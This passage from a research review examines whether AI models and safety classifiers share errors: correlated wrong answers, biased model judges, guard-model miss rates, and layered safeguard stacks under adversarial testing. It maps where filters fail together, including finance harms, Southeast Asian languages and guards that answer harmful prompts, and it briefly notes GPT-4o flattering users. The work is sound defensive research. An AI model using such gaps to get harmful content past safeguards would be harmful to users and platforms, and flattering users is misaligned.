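Many of these advocates have an interest in promoting sharing. François is ROOST's founding president, and Surman and Bdeir wrote for its partner Mozilla. They rely mostly on practitioners' experience. A test comparing small companies' own filters with shared ones would be more convincing. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. This suggests that a small deployer could build a good filter if it had that kind of data, but few do.

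More people also look for flaws in shared tools. Platformer compares these tools to open-source security software, in which outsiders find vulnerabilities sooner and companies can apply fixes faster. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can find a faulty line by reading source code, while testers usually have to try inputs to discover what a classifier misses. Access to the model still helps testers. François and colleagues point out that some standard measures of accuracy require a classifier's probability scores, which some closed services don't provide.

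Both users and experts can find flaws. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis (2005) proposed that identical copies of a program share the work of watching for faults and alert one another. They estimated that 15,000 copies of the web server Apache could do this while slowing each copy by 6%. Deployers with the same filter could similarly pool their discoveries. Suppose each of 100 deployers independently has a 1% chance per week of noticing a particular gap in its filter. A deployer with its own filter would take 100 weeks on average to notice the gap. If all 100 shared the filter and reported what they found, the first discovery would take an average of 1.6 weeks.

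### How fast a repair reaches everyone

The other deployers benefit only once they have the repaired filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hosted model with an open one. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that its April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have recalled its open model gpt-oss-120b the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt updates.

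ROOST describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back" and presents this permanence as a strength. Deployers don't have to worry about losing the filter, but OpenAI also can't recall a flawed version.

Developers seem slow to change the models they have downloaded. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use pre-trained models. The projects changed their models between one release and the next in 406 of 2,814 cases (14%), a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. Most of the changes were additions, so old models tended to stay in use beside new ones. The projects used models for many purposes, so deployers may treat a known hole in a safety filter more urgently than a typical model update.

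The way developers publish models adds to the delay. According to *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), they often put a new version in a separate repository instead of adding it to the old one. A product that loads its filter from the old address will keep loading the old version. A published repair can also show attackers the flaw in the old version, which puts deployers who don't update at greater risk. The claim that one fix protects everyone is therefore much stronger for hosted filters than for downloaded ones. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Banyongrakkul and colleagues report how many days a repaired safety classifier takes to reach most of its deployers, which is the figure that would matter most.

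### Why harmful messages aren't like jobs

The hiring argument works because the number of jobs is fixed and each person can take only one. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a case where it fails. If every jury used the same ranking, one actor could win every prize, and more actors would win nothing than if the juries judged separately. Safety filters are more like the juries, because they don't compete for messages. Each filter blocks everything above a fixed threshold, a case that Hedden and Raghavan set aside for jobs. Without competition, the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't apply either.

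Suppose ten products each have a filter that misses 10% of harmful messages. On average, a harmful message gets through one of the ten products whether or not they share a filter. If they share one, the message gets through all ten 10% of the time and none the rest of the time. If the filters are independent, it gets through all ten about once in ten billion cases, but through at least one 65% of the time.

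Sharing is safer when a single failure is enough to do the harm. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one chatbot to provide them and can try each in turn. Ten chatbots with independent filters give that person ten chances, while ten with the same filter give one. Schneier made a similar point about networks, which are only as secure as their weakest part. Independent filters are safer when the harm comes from every filter failing, as when someone's abuse reaches a victim on every platform.

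Independent filters are better for people who are blocked by mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how shared errors can make several tries at an opportunity more like a single try. For example, if a shared filter wrongly blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, every product with that filter will refuse to answer. If the products had independent filters, one of them would probably answer.

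Cohen and colleagues also show that separate models can fail the same people if they share training data. If one person in 1,000 belongs to some group, a random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group. Every model trained on that dataset may reject the group's members, even if its overall accuracy is high. With 5,000 people, the chance of leaving the group out falls to 0.7%.

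Whether deployers should share filters and models thus depends partly on facts that researchers can measure. If different models fail on the same inputs anyway, variety would achieve little. Researchers can also measure how much of what one safeguard misses is caught by a second. If jailbreaks written for one model work on others, using different models would do little to hinder attackers. Critics of sharing also expect its harm to fall repeatedly on the same people, which researchers can check by following individuals across many systems.

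## Whether models from different makers make the same mistakes

A bank that buys models from two companies is less exposed if one of them has an outage or withdraws its model, but it is safer from mistakes only if the two models get different questions wrong. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can score thousands of answers automatically and see which wrong answer each model chose.

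### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the results behind two leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

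| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong choices were random | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance. The rate expected by chance is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

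Some of these pairs are closely related. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is a version of the other that can also read images, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, on about 3,000 questions, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A deployer that switched between these two suppliers' models would have kept almost all the same mistakes.

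Kim and colleagues studied what makes models agree using regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. They looked at pairs of models on Hugging Face with average accuracy, different makers and different architectures (basic network designs). When both models in such a pair were wrong, they agreed about 40% of the time. Sharing a maker added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Together these effects equal only about half of the 27-point gap between unrelated models and random choice, so most of the agreement has some other cause.

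On HELM, having the same maker raised two models' agreement by just 2.2 points. Agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models' accuracy was one standard deviation above average, even if they came from different companies. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more alike in their simulated markets. In a summary for general readers, Kim and colleagues wrote that different models "may be converging under the hood". If so, the models that deployers most want to buy also add the least variety.

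### A measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Their Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

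A value of 0 means that the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 is the maximum. Observed agreement accounts for each model's confidence in every option, so a near tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement. For expected agreement, Goel and colleagues assume that a model's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should both be right on 64% of them and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%.

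The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, it rose in all 14 subjects.

Part of the cause may be the training that turns a base model into an assistant. CAPA between Falcon3 (a model from Abu Dhabi) and Llama 3.1 was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies use similar collections of instructions and answers for this step. They also doubt that a new architecture would be enough to make models differ. Architecture may still have some effect, because a Falcon3 assistant with an unusual architecture, Mamba, scored only 0.07 against Llama. These comparisons involve very few models.

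Shared training data could also explain a result that interests insurers, who lose most when many customers make claims at once. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, fine-tuned eight language models on the same set of financial news. The models' errors were more widely correlated than those of the image classifiers in the same study. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' similar architectures, but all eight also learned from the same examples, as guard models from different companies do when they share a public dataset.

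### Models that mark other models' answers

Similarity matters most when one model checks another. Developers often use a language model to judge another model's answers because people can't read them all. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it is likely to mark the mistake as correct. In the HELM data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and the overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own maker.

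A judge from another company can still favor models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because strong judges resemble other strong models, which earn higher marks. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

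The largest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in the test, acting as a judge, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen2.5 model got 41%. A deployer that used this judge to choose between the two would have picked the weaker model, which was from the same family as the judge.

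Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that a model's similarity to its judge causes the higher marks. Testing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Hard questions can look like shared flaws

Item difficulty alone can make unrelated models look alike. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each get every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones. On hard questions, whether one model succeeds has no bearing on whether the other does. Each model is right 80% of the time, so from accuracy alone one would expect them to agree (both right or both wrong) on

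(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

of the questions. But they agree on every easy question, and on hard ones with probability (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52. In total they agree on

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.52) = 0.76

of the questions. Both are wrong on 8%, which is twice the 4% that independent errors would give. The correlation between their errors is

(0.08 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25

even though they share nothing. If each question has four options and wrong choices fall evenly, CAPA for these two models is about 0.15.

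Tempting wrong answers would raise the figure that Kim and colleagues used, which is how often two models agree when both are wrong. Hard questions alone wouldn't raise it, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose three quarters of the models that make a mistake choose the same one of three wrong options, and an eighth choose each of the other two. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 0.59, almost exactly the average on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and they call for a measure that allows for both.

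Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explains why better models are more alike, and concluded that it doesn't. They grouped questions by how many models had answered them correctly and found that similarity was nearly the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. However, their formula for expected agreement still treats every question as equally hard.

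Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, built difficulty into the expectation itself. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and the new analysis used the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on 14,042 HELM questions and 451 models on 11,994 from Hugging Face. It relies on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time:

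P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounts for tempting wrong answers. They then subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and measured how these differences correlated between models.

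Fitting each model's ability but giving every item the same difficulty produced strong correlations, as in the earlier studies. Once difficulty could vary, much of the correlation disappeared. For some pairs of models on HELM, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Treating whole questions as items, instead of single options, hardly changed the results.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a small working paper, reports the same pattern on other data. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, but the median correlation left after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. In a new test of ten models, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

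### Why OpenAI's models look unrelated on their own

A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows why these results are not enough to conclude that models from different makers are close to independent once difficulty is taken into account. When they repeated the analysis with only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the models looked uncorrelated. The correlation among them appeared as Jo and colleagues added models from other companies.

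Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so researchers have to estimate it from the models' own answers. If the data include only OpenAI's models and all of them get a question wrong, researchers will estimate that the question is very hard, which is enough to explain the shared failure. If Google's and Anthropic's models are added and several of them get it right, the question can't be that hard, and the failure begins to look like something OpenAI's models have in common.

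Jo and colleagues saw the same effect with simpler models whose relationships they controlled. They trained 40 random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The forests seemed unrelated when compared only with each other, but correlated when the comparison included other types of model. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect where it is strongest, because if all the models on HELM have the same blind spot, this method will count the questions in it as hard.

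Adding detail to the expectation doesn't solve the problem, because a detailed enough expectation can explain away any amount of agreement, as Jo and colleagues proved. With two models, every question falls into one of four types: both models right, only the first right, only the second right, or both wrong. If the type counts as a property of the question, knowing it determines both models' results, so learning how one model did doesn't help predict how the other did. The two models are then independent by definition, even if one is an exact copy of the other.

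With m models, there are at most 2ᵐ types, and the same argument works. In practice, as Jo and colleagues used more numbers to describe each item and model, up to 64 each, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards.

The theorem shows that data on right and wrong answers alone can't settle whether real models are independent, because researchers first have to decide which kinds of agreement need no explanation. A researcher who considers difficulty a fact about the question will find less monoculture than one who suspects a question is hard because every company trained on the same web pages. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose their expectation on theoretical grounds, use a varied set of models, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

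Jo and colleagues applied this advice to their own data by giving each model two abilities instead of one. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to a single scale that closely followed overall accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or just too alike to compare. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters, which tended to match their developers and families and weren't explained by strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models.

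### What a second supplier can change

A deployer needs two measurements. The first is raw joint failure, the share of inputs on which several products fail at once. It determines how many people are affected, whatever the cause. The second is the correlation between failures that remains after adjusting for how difficult the inputs are. It helps show whether a different model would have reduced the number of people affected.

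The two unrelated models in the earlier example were both wrong on 8% of questions. Now imagine two other models, also right 80% of the time, in a test where every question is equally hard. A flaw from common training data gives their errors a correlation of 0.25, so they too are both wrong on 8% of questions. The raw figures are identical, but the remedies differ:

| | Some questions are hard | Models share a flaw |
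|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 8% |
| Both wrong after replacing one with an unrelated, equally accurate model | 8% | 4% |
| Both wrong if the products use identical copies of one model | 20% | 20% |

In the first case, this kind of replacement doesn't help, and the deployers need a model that is better at hard questions. In the second, a new supplier halves joint failure. If copies of a model always give the same answer, as in the last row, two different models can be far better than one shared model even when hard questions make them fail together. A high correlation between makers therefore doesn't prove that variety is useless.

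The adjusted correlation is also limited because these studies define "hard" as hard for the models in the data. If current training methods leave all of those models without some skill, the adjustment hides a shared weakness that a very different model might not have. The adjusted correlation therefore shows whether another model like the existing ones would have helped.

A less similar model may also be a worse one. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real CVs, and compared the results with human ratings. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the weakest candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and the strongest when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those recent models were more alike than models picked at random, but they were also more accurate, and in this case the accuracy helped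 more than the extra variety would have.

### Which models differ most

Deployers may need a better guide than the company's name to whether models fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one in how models write. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, and collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt. They then compared the texts using file compression. A compression program saves space by storing repeated patterns only once, so if two texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have patterns in common. They also compressed scrambled versions of the texts and removed the part of the result that these explained, so that the comparison would measure the order of the characters and not just which characters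 a model uses most.

The 38 models then took ten other tests, on subjects from school mathematics to expert-level science. Tieman and Markou counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer and compared this with the rate expected by chance. They used the other 36 models' answers to allow for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and those with the least similar writing scored 0.086. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer errors on all ten tests, though on six the link was too weak to rule out chance. Similarity in meaning between answers made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least.

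Even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than expected. But the expected rate is based on each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could explain some of the excess, as in the worked example. Tieman and Markou also haven't tested whether a system built from the least similar models makes fewer mistakes. A bank could use their method without access to a model's parameters or training data, which suppliers of closed models rarely provide.

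Tests with numerical answers point to even greater overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* concerns rough estimates of unknown quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. The number of independent models that would give the same benefit from averaging is

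n / [1 + (n − 1) r]

where n is the number of models and r is the correlation. For 30 models with r = 0.591, this is 1.65, so nearly all of the benefit of asking 30 models is lost. Mistakes in the answer key would make every model look wrong in the same direction, but removing the suspect questions changed the result very little.

### Whether shared errors reach human forecasters

Errors that models share would do more damage if people adopted them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro, who describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise", found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors.

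That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because measuring all three models against the same outcome is enough to make their errors correlate. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between forecasts of 10% and 50%. Their forecasts are independent, but the outcome contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to both sets of errors, while each coin adds only 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84. The better evidence for a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

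Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to test whether forecasters had picked up the models' errors. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards what eventually happened, as forecasts should when news comes in. After Spiro allowed for this, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and theirs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

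The test could have missed a real influence, because with 179 questions it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed. Any forecaster who consulted a chatbot would also have been using an older model, because Spiro used the crowd's first forecast after 1 February 2023, when none of the three models had been released. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they had little reason to copy a model. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model (0.161).

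Spiro also compared the biases of people and models by topic. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two were already similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. The models may therefore have learned these biases from what people had written. If so, companies that train on the same public writing are likely to reproduce them, even if they do everything else differently. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, though one would expect it to rise if people were copying the models. Neither correlation is reliable, because there were only five topics, one with as few as six questions.

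## Whether safety classifiers miss the same content, and what a second one adds

Adding a second safety classifier to a chatbot is useful only if it catches harmful messages that the first one misses. Benchmarks usually score each classifier separately, so they measure how much each one misses but not how many of the same messages both miss.

### How much guard models miss

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and six general language models on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public test sets. The comparison below leaves out the set on everyday moral judgements because guard models aren't meant to make them.

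| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis (NVIDIA) | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Average of the general models | 18.2% | 32.9% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma also missed far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which partly explains its misses. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with two of the test sets.

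Some of the misses may come from the threshold deployers use to block content. A guard model estimates the probability that content is harmful, and deployers usually block content that scores above 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that on content from Southeast Asia, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma balanced misses and false alarms best at a threshold of about 0.1. Deployers can change the threshold without retraining the model, but those who keep it at 0.5 share the misses it causes.

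Hu's results also show that a filter can have different weaknesses from the model it is based on. The general models included assistant versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on which ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 are based. On the same six test sets, Gemma 2 missed 8% of harmful items, while ShieldGemma missed 50%. Llama 3.1 missed 9% and flagged 82% of harmless items, while Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and flagged 5%. Training a model as a guard can therefore make it flag fewer harmless items but miss more harmful ones.

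This comparison is rough. When Hu swapped the letters for the two possible answers, Llama 3.1's false alarm rate on one test set fell from 97% to 33%, so much of its over-flagging came from the format of the question. A chatbot may also answer a message it would label as harmful if asked to classify it.

### What separate scores leave open

The share of harmful items that both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed could be anywhere from 0% to 34.5%, given their separate miss rates. It would be 17.3% if their misses were independent. Hu published every model's decision on every item, so anyone can count the items that both missed.

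*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, about two thirds of them harmful. At least seven guards failed on 291 of the prompts. If the guards had failed independently, at their observed error rates for harmful and harmless prompts, seven or more would have failed on only about 140.

The guards therefore failed together about twice as often as independent guards would have, but the count doesn't show why. Some prompts are hard for any model, and four of the ten guards are derived from Llama, so either could have contributed. The failures may also include outputs that Young's software couldn't read as a label.

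If two classifiers' error rates add up to more than 100%, both must be wrong on some of the same prompts. On 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, Qwen3Guard was wrong on 66% and Llama Guard 3 on 75%, so both were wrong on at least 41%. Young acknowledges that the prompts may be biased towards kinds that seemed likely to succeed, so the overlap on ordinary messages could be much smaller.

Qwen3Guard had scored 91% on prompts from public collections, and Young suspects that its training data included some of them. Llama Guard 3's score also fell, from 51% to 25%, but the mix of prompts explains this drop more simply. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, and Llama Guard 3 correctly lets nearly all harmless prompts through. Almost all of the new prompts were harmful, and it detected harmful prompts poorly in both sets.

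### Gaps in the same places

Filters from different companies can also have the same gap because their policies leave out the same harms. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from the written policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. They then had language models write texts that broke the rules, along with similar texts that didn't. The result was more than 100,000 items in eight fields, which they used to test 19 guards. The table shows the percentage of harmful items that six of the guards caught in four of these fields:

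| Guard | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 14.7 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.4 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 69.8 |
| WildGuard | 85.1 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 90.0 |

The finance items concern harms such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. A bank that screened messages with both Azure Content Safety and ShieldGemma would still have missed about 99% of these items, mostly because each filter's policy covers only four types of harm.

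Like item difficulty, a gap in policy can make unrelated filters look alike, and the effect can be much stronger. Suppose half of all harmful messages are hateful and half are fraudulent. Two unrelated filters each catch 90% of the hateful messages, independently of each other, and none of the fraudulent ones. Each filter misses 55% of harmful messages overall, and both miss

(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.505

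of them. Independent misses would give 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.303, so the correlation between the filters' misses is (0.505 − 0.303) / (0.55 × 0.45) = 0.82.

A second filter adds much more if its policy is wider than the first's than if it has the same gap. Adding Granite Guardian 3B to Azure's filter would have raised the share of harmful finance items the bank caught from zero to 86%. Granite Guardian's scores imply that it flagged only about 4% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 49% of the harmful finance items, but about half of the items it flagged were harmless, which is no better than flagging at random on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

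Good coverage of ordinary content doesn't guarantee protection against deliberate attackers. Kang and colleagues found that the 5-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian caught 74% of ordinary finance items and WildGuard caught 77%. They also ran adversarial tests on items that five of the strongest guards had all caught at first. In the finance tests, Granite Guardian missed 84% and WildGuard missed 4%.

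Safety filters also share a weakness in Southeast Asian languages. Tasawong and colleagues tested filters in seven of these languages, pairing each item with an English version. They scored how well each filter separated harmful from harmless content across all thresholds, with 100 as a perfect score. On general prompts, every filter did worse in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, by 5.7 points on average. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

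| Filter | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 |

Adding a filter from a different company could help, though it wouldn't remove the weakness in Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard 3 scored higher in the Southeast Asian languages tested than Azure's filter did in English.

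The filters scored about 36 points lower on requests for content that breaks local customs or taboos than on general prompts. This happened in English as well as in the local languages, so translating messages into English first wouldn't solve the problem. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which tends to be lower when a smaller share of the items counts as harmful.

People from the region also disagreed about the correct labels, more so for cultural content than for general content. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, for example, and others considered it unsafe. When there was no clear majority, Tasawong and colleagues labelled the item "sensitive" and counted it as safe if it was a prompt and harmful if it was a response. Two filters can therefore "miss" the same item because both follow a defensible view of harm that differs from the label.

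Similar scores are also weak evidence that two filters have learned the same things. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser et al., 2026) describes a small classifier, also called GLiGuard, trained on the same data as WildGuard but with a different architecture and less than a twentieth of the parameters. The paper compares the two using F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much harmful content a filter catches with how often its flags are right. On five sets of prompts, their scores differed by at most 4.5 points, but Alibaba's Qwen3Guard also scored within 5.4 points of WildGuard on all five. On two of the four tests that used chatbots' responses, GLiGuard and WildGuard were about 20 points apart despite their shared training data.

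### Guards that answered the prompt

In Young's tests, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety guard and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 also failed in a different way, sometimes answering a harmful prompt instead of labelling it. Young's software detected long, conversational outputs in 13.6% of Nemotron's responses and 11.1% of Granite Guardian's, and a manual check of a sample confirmed the pattern. Some outputs contained the harmful material requested, such as complete disinformation articles.

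Young suspects the cause is that the guards were built from chat models. Developers first trained these models to be helpful assistants, and the later safety training may not have fully replaced that behavior. If so, guards from different companies can fail in the same way, even if they use different base models, because their developers followed similar steps. Young didn't test this explanation, for example by comparing these guards with classifiers that had never been chat models.

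The damage depends on what the product does when the guard returns three paragraphs of text instead of "safe" or "unsafe". If the product blocks the message, the user sees a refusal. If it blocks only messages labeled "unsafe", the harmful prompt reaches the base model. Users would see the guard's own answer only if the product passed it on.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured overlap within a safeguard stack. Their stack had seven parts:

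- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the base model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the base model to refuse
- a voting system that runs the base model on several slightly altered copies of a message and returns an answer from the majority

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran adversarial tests on 100 harmful behaviours that a model shouldn't help with, repeating each test three times. Most of the results below are for Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that readily complies with harmful requests. They chose it because researchers can study whether safeguards fail together only if the safeguards sometimes fail. They repeated the work on Llama 2, which refuses more readily.

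They argue that people confuse three different quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

| Quantity | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared behaviours | Do the same harmful behaviours get past each safeguard? | A separate adversarial test against each safeguard |
| Shared inputs | Do two safeguards fail on the same message? | The same messages for every safeguard |
| Whole stack | What gets past all the safeguards together? | An adversarial test against the assembled stack |

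Two filters can miss the same harmful behaviour without missing the same message. Suppose one message about a dangerous chemical gets past filter A and a differently worded one gets past filter B. If B would catch the message that A missed, and A would catch the one that B missed, a stack containing both filters blocks both messages. An attacker would need a third message that gets past A and B at once, and testing the filters separately doesn't show whether one exists. The formula for two filters' joint misses applies only when both filters are given the same inputs.

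Without any safeguard, two runs of the same test succeeded on largely the same behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.620. Overlap between two safeguards would be evidence about the safeguards themselves only if it exceeded this baseline. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded it, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty because the three estimates behind the average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

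Most of the overlap came from item difficulty. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 once Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how easily each behaviour could be drawn from the unprotected model. An automated grader had judged which tests succeeded, so one of the researchers also labelled 618 responses by hand. With those labels, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the baseline.

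The safeguards were not independent, since a correlation of 0.6 means many joint failures. The study couldn't trace those failures to anything that particular safeguards had in common, but such a link would have been hard to find in these tests. Four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing, so comparing two of them is much like comparing two runs without safeguards. The guard model blocked so much that it left few failures to compare. The stack also had only one guard model, so the study can't show whether two guard models miss the same content.

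Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 messages from the earlier tests. The guard model blocked 786 of them. One text filter and one probe blocked none, so the correlation between their failures was 1.000. Comparison with the unprotected model showed that neither had any effect. Without that comparison, they would look like two detectors with identical blind spots.

**Whole stack.** The last test shows what a deployer gains by adding safeguards. The predictions in this table assume that a behaviour gets past a stack only if it got past every safeguard in the separate tests:

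| Safeguards | Got past the strongest one alone | Predicted for the stack | Got past the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model made no measurable difference. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member alone. Six weak safeguards together did somewhat better than the best of them, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted.

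Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between safeguards. For the two text filters, chance is a simpler explanation. Whether a test succeeds on a given behaviour is partly luck. Two runs against the unprotected model, each succeeding on 74% of behaviours with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only

(0.74 × 0.74) + (0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26) = 0.667

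of them. That is close to the 65% predicted for the two text filters, which blocked almost nothing. The prediction treats an unlucky run as protection. A deployer that combines separate test results in this way will overestimate its stack even if its safeguards don't affect one another.

### One guard, two tests

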